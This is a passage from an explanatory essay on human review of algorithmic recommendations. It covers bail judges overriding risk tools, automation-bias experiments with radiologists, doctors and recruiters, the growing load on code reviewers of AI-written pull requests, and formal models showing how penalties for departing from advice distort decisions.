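The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, which predicted little. They were more lenient than the better judges when the court's pretrial staff had noted an aggravating factor, which predicted misconduct. They also relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better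 ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race.

One test measured how judges reacted to news that should not have affected their later decisions. A judge would hear the case of a defendant arrested for a killing or another violent felony while out on bail, usually after a different judge had released him. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The algorithm rated most of the additional people detained as low-risk, and the misconduct rate barely changed.

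The comparison between "high-skill" and "low-skill" judges is rough. Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the high-skill group if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group can include judges who probably did worse. They also say that their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably, though the average judge had about 610 cases and overrode the algorithm in roughly 110 of them. A bank that wanted to let only its best officers override its algorithm would need a great many overrides from each officer to identify the best ones.

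It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond bail. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who more often overrode a test made worse hires. They also cite one in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. They conclude that no single policy on human oversight is right everywhere, and suggest teaching judges which facts matter or adding those facts to the algorithm.

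### Who answers for a rule?

If most overrides do harm, the bank could make its 12% cut-off binding. The officer would then have no decision to make, so it would make little sense to ask him to justify the result. The bank adopted the rule and is the obvious party to answer for it.

Discretion can also hide a choice that a rule would force someone to make. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, so whether a defendant was released depended partly on which judge was on duty, and no one had to justify that. In the formal model Angelova and colleagues use, the algorithm's threshold represents its designer's preference about how many people to release. If judges had to follow the threshold, the court would have to choose one release rate and explain it.

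A rule is also easier to examine than an officer's judgement. An auditor could run last year's applications through cut-offs of 12% and 15% and list everyone whose result changed. If the rule was wrong, one correction would apply to all later applicants. The bank could also no longer use the excuse that the officer could have said no. The rule therefore leaves an identifiable organisation that a court can question and a regulator can fine, though it does not settle who is morally to blame.

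### What a misconduct rate leaves out

One objection is that judges may have good reasons that misconduct rates don't capture. Angelova and colleagues can answer much of this objection for bail decisions. The law there allows only one aim, and 91% of judges still did worse when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. In separate comparisons by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

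Suppose a judge releases a mother of three and detains a man with no dependants who poses a slightly lower risk. This is a mistake by the study's measure and under the law, though many people would disagree. The measure also counts an arrest as misconduct even if the person did nothing. Few decisions have such a narrow legal purpose. Angelova and colleagues accept that it is much harder to tell whether discretion makes decisions more accurate in sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

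They think their test could work for lending, and it could if the bank assigned files to officers more or less at random and repayment was all that mattered. The groomer would dispute the second condition. She might say that the hospital bill should count even if it predicted nothing, because nobody should lose a business for having been ill. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, she disagrees with the bank's judgement rather than its prediction, and default rates can't settle that disagreement.

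### Does anyone owe her a hearing?

A second objection is that the bank owes the groomer a person who will listen, even if listening makes its decisions slightly worse. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that much of the debate about oversight concerns the professional who uses the system, when it should focus on whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and help shape it. Some laws already grant a right to human intervention for related reasons.

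The bail study can't refute this, but it does show that defendants may get little of a hearing even when a judge has discretion. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Replacing those judges with a rule would have taken very little away from the defendants. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about how judges would do if they listened properly.

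A bank could also have an employee hear the groomer's case without the power to override the rule. The employee could correct her file and record the cause of her bankruptcy, and the rule could then take account of it. That would be enough if whoever wrote the rule had foreseen her reason. Otherwise, the employee could only sympathise. A sensible compromise would allow overrides when an applicant brings a relevant fact that the model lacks, and require the officer to write it down. This is close to what the better judges seem to have done. It would not satisfy people who think she is owed mercy as well as accuracy, and they would have to accept that someone bears any resulting harm, whether that is the bank or, in bail cases, a victim.

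### Can anyone question the rule?

The argument that the organisation will answer for its rule holds only if people can reach the organisation. A defendant can see the judge, but the groomer doesn't know that the threshold setter exists, and the public learned of naviHealth's 1% target from internal documents that reporters obtained. A binding rule whose author can't be reached would be an accountability sink. To avoid this, the bank would have to publish the cut-off and the reasons for it, name an executive who can change it, and let someone outside the bank review that person's decisions. The bank could do all of this, but removing the override button doesn't make it more likely to do so.

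A binding rule also makes its mistakes harder to find. Athey and colleagues' model implies that the officer will put less work into files he has no authority to decide, so he is less likely to notice when the bank's model has started making errors. Angelova and colleagues could test the bail algorithm only because judges had disagreed with it and with one another. A bank that makes its cut-off binding would lose that kind of evidence. To find out whether it is refusing the right people, it would have to approve some applicants above 12% at random and accept the losses.

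## Whether reviewers still judge for themselves

An override button helps the dog groomer only if the loan officer uses it when the software is wrong and not when it is right. To do that, he has to form his own view of the file.

### Errors of commission and omission

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a loan officer refuses a good applicant because the software recommended refusal. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, the officer might approve a loan backed by forged bank statements because the software, which doesn't check for forgeries, flagged nothing.

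*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, measured how often people missed events or followed wrong instructions when they had an automated aid. Students did a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct, and some also had an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students were not pilots and nobody's life was at risk, so these percentages are weak evidence of how pilots would perform in a real cockpit.

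*Computer Says No* (2021) describes automation bias as a failure to question a wrong suggestion or look for more information. By that description, checking whether the officer opened the bank statements is a better test for automation bias than checking whether he agreed with the suggestion.

### Agreement is not the same as deference

If the software is right on 95 files out of 100, an officer who reads everything and never makes a mistake will agree with it 95 times. An officer who accepts every recommendation without reading the file will agree 100 times. A manager can't tell from an agreement rate in the high nineties whether an officer is reading the files. She would need to know what the officer would have decided without the recommendation.

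*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the results of a pretrial risk tool in some cases but not in others. Seeing the results made little overall difference to the judge's decisions, so when the judge agreed with the tool, it was mostly because the judge would have decided the same way without it.

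In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used data on more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consult a risk tool when deciding bail. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as they returned to their old habits. Albright's much larger estimate for the same state concerns marginal cases, so both findings may be right.

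Reviewers who ignore a tool may also be judging badly. Most of the bail judges in the previous section did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for the habit of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. People can also trust a tool too much. Green cites evidence that police officers have followed an algorithm's wrong advice when nobody required them to. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which failing is more common depends partly on the type of task and on how much of it the machine does.

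### How often do reviewers catch a mistake?

Reviewers vary widely in how much they still judge for themselves. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, choosing correctly just over 45% of the time, compared with 82% when it was right, but they still misclassified most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

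*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a similar trial with a language model. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice contained no errors. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases than GPT-4o, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and doctors who seldom see a mistake have less reason to check for one.

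Reviewers did better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines a period when a software fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

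One likely reason for the difference is that the call workers had information of their own. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could clash with something they already knew. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly analysed. The loan officer is more like a call worker if he has spoken to the groomer and more like a radiologist if he sees only the form. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that complex tasks and time pressure can also increase over-reliance, and the officer has only four minutes per file.

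### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less when they trust a machine more, a more accurate machine might lead to worse decisions. Athey and colleagues' model allowed for this, and Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters he hired through a freelance platform. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were right.

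He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, or no AI. The instructions included the AI's accuracy. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, and their accuracy on the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

| AI | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
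| None | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

The recruiters with the worse AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those with no AI, and this result is statistically strong. But they clicked to uncover more information about as often, so it is less clear what they did with the extra ten seconds.

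The evidence that recruiters with the worse AI also made better decisions is much weaker. They were one percentage point more accurate than recruiters with the better AI, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time by chance. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that took account of recruiters' confidence in each answer. On that score, the gap is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Most of the worse AI's advantage came from more experienced recruiters.

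Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, thinks the result has been oversold. Recruiters with the better AI were about two points more accurate than recruiters with none, though that gap may be chance as well, and he quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as claiming that they did worse. He also points out that the instructions said one AI had made "a few" mistakes and the other "some", so nobody can tell whether recruiters reacted to the accuracy or to the description. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more hopeful about the difference in time.

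His main objection is that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself, and the recruiters using it brought that down to 74%. They would have done better if they had stopped judging for themselves and followed the AI.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of what went wrong. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *F* the share of recommendations that recruiters followed, and *A* the recruiters' own accuracy. Each decision is a yes or a no, so following a wrong recommendation always produces a mistake and rejecting one always produces the right answer. The share of wrong recommendations that recruiters accepted is then

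½ + (*F* − *A*) / 2(1 − *a*).

For the better AI, the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters corrected is ½ + (0.739 − 0.744)/0.30, or about 48%. In 100 applications, the AI got 15 wrong and recruiters corrected about seven of them, a higher rate than the radiologists achieved. But recruiters also overturned just over 18 of the 85 correct recommendations.

The same formula implies that recruiters with the worse AI caught about 95% of its mistakes and rejected 31% of its good recommendations. That catch rate is hard to believe for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so these estimates are somewhat doubtful. They still suggest that these recruiters lost more accuracy by rejecting good recommendations than by accepting bad ones.

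### Following the advice one already agrees with

Reviewers may also accept advice that suits them and reject the rest. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They trained two AIs on data from about 500 people, who did a task that measured effort and played a game that measured trustworthiness. They optimised a "generic" AI for accuracy, and it favoured men and Germans. They designed the other to be fair with respect to gender and nationality. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, with recommendations from one of the AIs or without any.

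The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Their oversight did not stop the discriminatory recommendations from biasing their choices against women and Italians. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own preferences still affected whom they picked. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode fair suggestions to suit their own prejudices.

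Blaming the professionals for missing the discrimination would be harsh. A recommendation to hire Karl rather than Giulia looks the same whether it comes from a fair AI or an unfair one, since Karl may be the better candidate. Discrimination shows up only across many decisions, and a reviewer sees them one at a time. The researchers therefore recommend that organisations test outcomes after people have acted on the AI's recommendations, as well as testing the AI beforehand.

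In follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They found the set-up relevant to their work but criticised which candidate characteristics it used and how it weighted them. Recruiters who had met the candidates might have behaved differently.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term *selective adherence* for following algorithmic advice mainly when it matches a stereotype. Their *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it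 came from the algorithm or the expert.

The selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, the only one with real officials (1,345 civil servants). It took place soon after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, and the finding is often reported as if it applied to officials in general. Gaudeul and colleagues cite separate research in which Dutch police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition.

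Selective adherence is hard to detect from the outside. An officer's record looks suspicious if he follows every recommendation, but not if he accepts "refuse" for applicants he dislikes and overrides it for those he likes. Because that record mixes agreement and disagreement, he may look more independent than a careful colleague who finds little to correct.

### Do warnings make people check?

Organisations that want reviewers to check more can warn them that the system makes mistakes or remind them that the decision is theirs. In *Check the Box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches in an experiment where participants used an AI-based dashboard to choose applicants for the next stage of hiring. One group received only general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and a third was told that they were responsible for the decision. The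 researchers also varied how heavily the dashboard summarised the applicants' data.

People who learned about errors checked the underlying information more thoroughly, but those who learned that they were responsible did not, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though careful people may be better at both checking and choosing.

The finding about responsibility seems to contradict earlier work. *Computer Says No* reports that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. The two results are compatible if accountability works only when people expect to be questioned. People can ignore a sentence in the instructions without consequence, whereas the groomer could ask the officer why he refused her. Even then, an officer may find it safer to explain why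 he followed the system than why he overruled it.

Warnings about errors also have limits. The doctors in Pakistan had far more than a warning, and wrong advice still misled them. *Computer Says No* cites evidence that reducing operators' mental load reduces automation bias. For the loan officer, a lighter load would mean fewer files.

### A software company doubles its output

Software development shows what can happen to review when AI makes the work much faster. A developer who wants to change a program submits a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reads the proposed change before the company merges it into the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers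 at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Developers roughly reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting the work into smaller pieces. Although He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output, they are less sure by how much, because developers chose when to start using it.

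The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

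These percentages don't show that the amount of human work increased. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval, like the officer's click, may follow a careful reading. If people had read the extra code as closely as the old, though, they would probably have found more to comment on, unless the code had improved or the AI reviewers had already pointed out the problems. The change affected code in general. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

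The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

The data are consistent with the lost human review never having caught much, but they don't establish it. Reviewers help decide what to merge, so the merge rate isn't an independent check on them. A team undoes a change only after somebody notices that it was bad, which is likely to take longer when fewer people read the code. He et al. say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. Review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and a company may not notice that this knowledge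 has been lost until something breaks.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. These findings can both be true if projects accept many AI contributions with little scrutiny and discuss the others at length.

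Whether code gets reviewed may depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated this gap. The review rate for a group labelled "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

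### Two hundred claims a day

Catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from a more demanding aim they call synergy, in which the reviewer corrects wrong outputs and also trusts the right ones.

A reviewer at an insurance company receives 200 claims a day, each with a recommendation to pay or deny, and the company records all 200 outcomes as human decisions. At two minutes each, the claims take her six hours and forty minutes. Ten of the system's recommendations are wrong. She catches four of those, which leaves six. She also wrongly changes 2% of the 190 correct recommendations, which adds an average of 3.8 errors a day. The total is 9.8 errors, compared with ten if nobody had reviewed the claims.

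Her agreement rate doesn't show this. She agrees with the system on about 192 claims, or 96%, while a perfect reviewer would agree on 190, or 95%. A colleague who changed eight claims a day at random would have almost the same rate as she does but would leave about 17 errors.

Whether her review improves the decisions depends heavily on how accurate the system is. In the table, her catch rate stays at 40% and her rate of wrong changes stays at 2%, while only the number of wrong recommendations varies.

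| Wrong recommendations | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 40 | 16.0 | 3.2 | 27.2 |

When the system makes 40 wrong recommendations, the reviewer removes almost a third of the errors, but when it makes only two, she more than doubles them. She breaks even between nine and ten. A company that hires her to check a poor system and then upgrades it may therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one without any change in how she works. In practice, she might check less once the system improves, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. She would then catch a smaller share of the wrong recommendations, but perhaps also spoil fewer good ones.

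The count gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes are seldom equally serious. If the four she catches are wrongful denials of surgery and the ones she adds are small overpayments, her day's work does far more good than a net reduction of a fifth of an error suggests. If she tends to catch overpayments and add wrongful denials, patients would be better off without her review.

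## How a recommendation changes what it costs to decide

The software's recommendation can change the loan officer's decision without changing his judgement of the dog groomer. He may read about the hospital bill, conclude that she is a good risk, and still click "refuse", because a loan that goes bad after an override will appear on his manager's monthly sheet, while a mistaken refusal won't appear anywhere.

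Suppose the loan officer treats the bank's money as his own and, after reading the file, puts the applicant's risk of default at 11%. Approving the loan would then earn 0.89 × $3,000 − 0.11 × $22,000, or about $250 on average, so he should approve it. But suppose a default after he had overridden the recommendation would hurt him as much as if the bank had lost another $5,000. The same calculation now gives an average loss of $300, so he refuses, even though he still puts her risk at 11%. He would approve the loan only if he put her risk below 10%.

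The officer read the file and believes the software made a mistake. His decision looks like automation bias from the outside, but it didn't come from trusting the software too much, so warning him that it makes mistakes wouldn't help.

### The cost of being wrong against advice

Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess built a formal model of this behaviour, which Albright treats as a theoretical counterpart to the Kentucky bail study. In the model, a person chooses between a safe action, such as refusing a loan or jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as approving the loan or releasing the defendant. The outcome *Y* is good or bad. The person and the machine both have the context *X*, and each also has private information, *H* for the human and *M* for the machine. The machine uses *X* and *M* to produce a recommendation *R*, and the person then takes an action *A*.

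Two kinds of mistake cost the organisation something. Playing safe when the outcome would have been good costs *c*<sub>I</sub>, and taking the risk when the outcome is bad costs *c*<sub>II</sub>. A person who shares the organisation's aims and has no recommendation takes the risk only if the probability of a bad outcome is at most

*p*\* = *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>).

With the bank's $3,000 and $22,000, this gives the familiar 12%.

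A recommendation can affect the decision in two ways. It may carry information, which changes the person's estimate of the probability. It may also change what a mistake costs the person, and McLaughlin and Spiess represent this with two extra losses:

- Δ<sub>II</sub> falls on someone who takes the risk against a "safe" recommendation when the outcome turns out bad.
- Δ<sub>I</sub> falls on someone who plays safe against a "risky" recommendation when the outcome would have been good.

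After a "safe" recommendation, the person therefore takes the risk only if the probability of a bad outcome is at most *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub>), which is lower than *p*\*. The organisation doesn't bear Δ<sub>II</sub>, so from its point of view the person chooses the safe option too often. In the model, a person can thus over-rely on a recommendation even when they interpret it correctly and reason without error.

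McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional and psychological reasons for the extra losses. A judge or doctor may want to avoid an audit, or may fear the consequences of departing from recommended procedure. People also tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and someone who takes the recommendation as the starting point may feel a failed departure from it as a loss. In both cases, the extra loss follows only from a mistake. The bank officer, by contrast, has to write a paragraph of reasons even when his override is right. Similarly, naviHealth's targets for staff who used nH Predict counted extra days whether or not the patient needed them.

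The greater the extra loss from wrongly departing from a recommendation, the more often people follow it. If that loss grows without limit, they depart only when they are certain. The damage tends to be greatest in hard cases. A doctor who is sure of the diagnosis has no penalty to fear, but one who faces a large chance of error either way may choose mainly to agree with the machine.

Without the extra losses, a recommendation that people interpret correctly can't make decisions worse on average, because they can always ignore it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the extra losses can create situations in which any recommendation is worse than none.

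### The patients between 20% and 50%

A simplified example, with invented numbers and only one of the two penalties, shows who pays for this. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the patient is ill, after she has taken account of the machine's advice. A missed illness costs *c*<sub>FN</sub> = 4 and a needless treatment costs *c*<sub>FP</sub> = 1. The machine advises against treatment, and *d* is the extra penalty to the doctor if she treats anyway and the patient turns out to be healthy. She treats if

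*p* × *c*<sub>FN</sub> > (1 − *p*) × (*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *d*).

If *d* is 0, she treats when *p* is above 1/5, or 20%. If *d* is 3, she treats only when *p* is above 4/8, or 50%. The patients who lose out are those the machine advised against treating and whose risk she puts between 20% and 50%. She doesn't treat them, even though she thinks treatment is right given the possible harm to them from treating and from not treating.

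Suppose a doctor correctly puts the risk of illness at 35% for each of 100 patients. Treating them all would mean 65 needless treatments, a harm of 65, while treating none would mean 35 missed illnesses, a harm of 140. The doctor still treats none, because she would face an added penalty of 3 for each healthy patient she treated, raising her own total for treating everyone from 65 to 260.

A penalty can also push her the other way. If the machine recommends treatment and she faces an extra penalty of 3 for missing an illness against that advice, her threshold for treating falls from 20% to 12.5%. She then treats patients whose chance of illness is between those figures, even though she thinks they would be better off without treatment.

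### A good cut-off for deciding may be a bad one for advising

Organisations commonly set a recommendation to the decision they would have the machine make on its own. The groomer's bank did this when it marked every score above 12% "refuse". McLaughlin and Spiess show that a cut-off chosen this way is often wrong for advice, even if nobody fears a penalty.

In their example, the human and the machine each see a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Neither sees the other's number. Suppose, as in the medical example, that taking a bad risk is four times as bad as playing safe needlessly. A machine deciding alone should play safe whenever its number is above 0.2. But if it is advising a human who sees the other number, the best cut-off is 0.5, because splitting the cases evenly gives the human the most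 useful information.

If *m* is the cut-off for advice, the expected loss in this example is *m*² + (1 − *m*)² times the loss with no advice. A cut-off of 0.5 halves the loss, but a cut-off of 0.2 reduces it by only 32%. At 0.2, the machine recommends safety in four cases out of five, so the human learns little from that recommendation.

If people also fear being wrong after going against a "safe" recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess find that the machine should generally give that recommendation less often. They prove this for small penalties, under some technical assumptions, and note some odd exceptions. For the bank, this would mean marking a file "refuse" only at some score above the ordinary cut-off for advice. The person setting the threshold would need to know how much her officers fear the monthly sheet, which credit-risk departments don't usually measure.

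### When no recommendation is better

The machine can also leave some cases without a recommendation. To see why that might help, suppose 17 of 200 patients are ill. The machine correctly estimates a 2% chance of illness for 100 of them and a 15% chance for the other 100. Both are below the 20% threshold for treatment, so it would recommend not treating any of them.

The doctor's own examination finds a worrying sign in 20 patients in the first group, one of whom is ill, and in 30 in the second, 12 of whom are ill. She can't tell which group a patient belongs to, and her penalty for needless treatment against advice is still 3.

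| The machine advises on | Whom the doctor treats | Needless treatments | Missed illnesses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All 50 with the sign | 37 | 4 | 53 |
| All 200 | Nobody | 0 | 17 | 68 |
| Only the 2% group | The 30 with the sign in the 15% group | 18 | 5 | 38 |

With no advice, she knows that 13 of the 50 patients with the sign are ill. That is 26%, above her threshold of 20%, so she treats all 50. If the machine gives advice on all 200 patients, she learns nothing new, since the advice is the same for everyone, but her threshold rises to 50% and she treats nobody. If it gives advice only on the 2% group, she gives 19 fewer needless treatments there but misses one more illness. In the 15% group she is free to act on what she found. She can also infer from the lack of advice that a patient is in the riskier group, which is partly why this arrangement works so well.

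McLaughlin and Spiess prove a general version. An algorithm that makes a recommendation only when it is confident that following its advice would beat the person's unassisted decision is "minimax optimal", which roughly means it protects best against the worst case. In the example, following the advice causes a harm of 8 in the 2% group, compared with 23 if the doctor decides alone, and a harm of 60 in the 15% group, compared with 30 if the doctor decides alone.

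The rule requires knowing how people decide without help. A hospital could find this out before it introduces the machine, but once every doctor uses it, there are no unassisted decisions left to study. A companion paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), gets this information from the control group of a hiring experiment. The most cautious version of its algorithm makes only one recommendation, which is to hire applicants of one personality type, because rejecting them could only be a mistake. Designers get bolder versions by assuming a stronger link between the cases where people follow advice and the cases they would otherwise have got wrong. The boldest version did best in the experiment, but the designers could learn this only by testing the different versions, because the control group's decisions alone could not have revealed it.

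In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to medicine. They use a second model, the auditor, to suppress predictions that are likely to be poor, partly out of concern that a system may be less accurate for some groups of patients. In the example above, however, the machine's 15% was accurate, and the advice did harm because the doctor knew something that the penalty discouraged her from using.

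A hospital might still hesitate to withhold a prediction from the doctor. If a patient in the 15% group died after a needless treatment, the family's lawyer could ask why the hospital hadn't shared the prediction.

### Bail by telephone in Kentucky

The model shows how a penalty for departing from advice would affect decisions, but not whether real decision-makers feel one. Testing that requires a case in which a recommendation is introduced while the underlying prediction stays the same, which Albright found in Kentucky.

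When somebody is arrested there, a court employee interviews them and telephones a judge within 24 hours, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. During the period studied, March 2011 to June 2013, the employee also used a checklist to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested from 0 to 24 points. A score of up to 5 was "low" risk, 6 to 13 was "moderate", and 14 or more was "high". Judges heard the risk level but not the score.

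Starting on 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how risk was scored. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions to make two comparisons. The first was between low- and moderate-risk cases before and after the law, with high-risk cases as a control group. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards the rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the control group, an increase of about 50%.

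The second comparison looks at defendants close to the cut-off, since somebody with 13 points is much like somebody with 14:

1. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.
2. Some of that gap had other causes. The judge heard "moderate" rather than "high", and defendants just below the cut-off were less likely to have a felony conviction.
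3. Both of those differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points.
4. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been reacting to a prediction they had never used rather than to the recommendation. Albright estimated how common this was from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the recommendation's effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is where the published figure of 30–40% for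 marginal cases comes from.

That range understates the uncertainty because it treats every estimate as exact except the one for how strongly judges react to the word "high". The data from before the law also cover less than three months. Still, the rise appears in the raw figures at every score from 0 to 13.

The effect also appears where the risk level should have given judges no new information. Albright separately examined people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points, whom any judge would recognise as low-risk. Judges had already spared 66% of them money bail, and that share rose by 14 or 15 percentage points.

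These results are compatible with Stevenson's finding that the same law hardly increased releases, because the two studies measure different things. A defendant who has to post money may find it and go home, so a judge can drop the requirement without changing who is in jail.

### Did the judges feel safer, or just obey?

Albright tests two theories. The first is that a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction. Judges in Kentucky already had the prediction, so if this theory were right, the law should have had no effect. The second is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake.

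In Albright's model, a judge who sets no money bail loses reputation if the defendant commits a crime. A judge who demands money is also worse off if the defendant stays in jail, though nobody can ever show that the detention was a mistake. If the legislature has recommended leniency, the judge can pass on some of the blame for a crime, so leniency puts less of her reputation at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that money bail leads to detention half the time, and that the judge gives a detention a weight of 1 and the blame for a crime a weight of 4. She is lenient if the risk of a crime is below 0.5/4, or 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the blame, she is lenient if the risk is below 25%.

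The evidence against the first theory is much stronger than the evidence for the second. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability, and several other explanations would also fit them.

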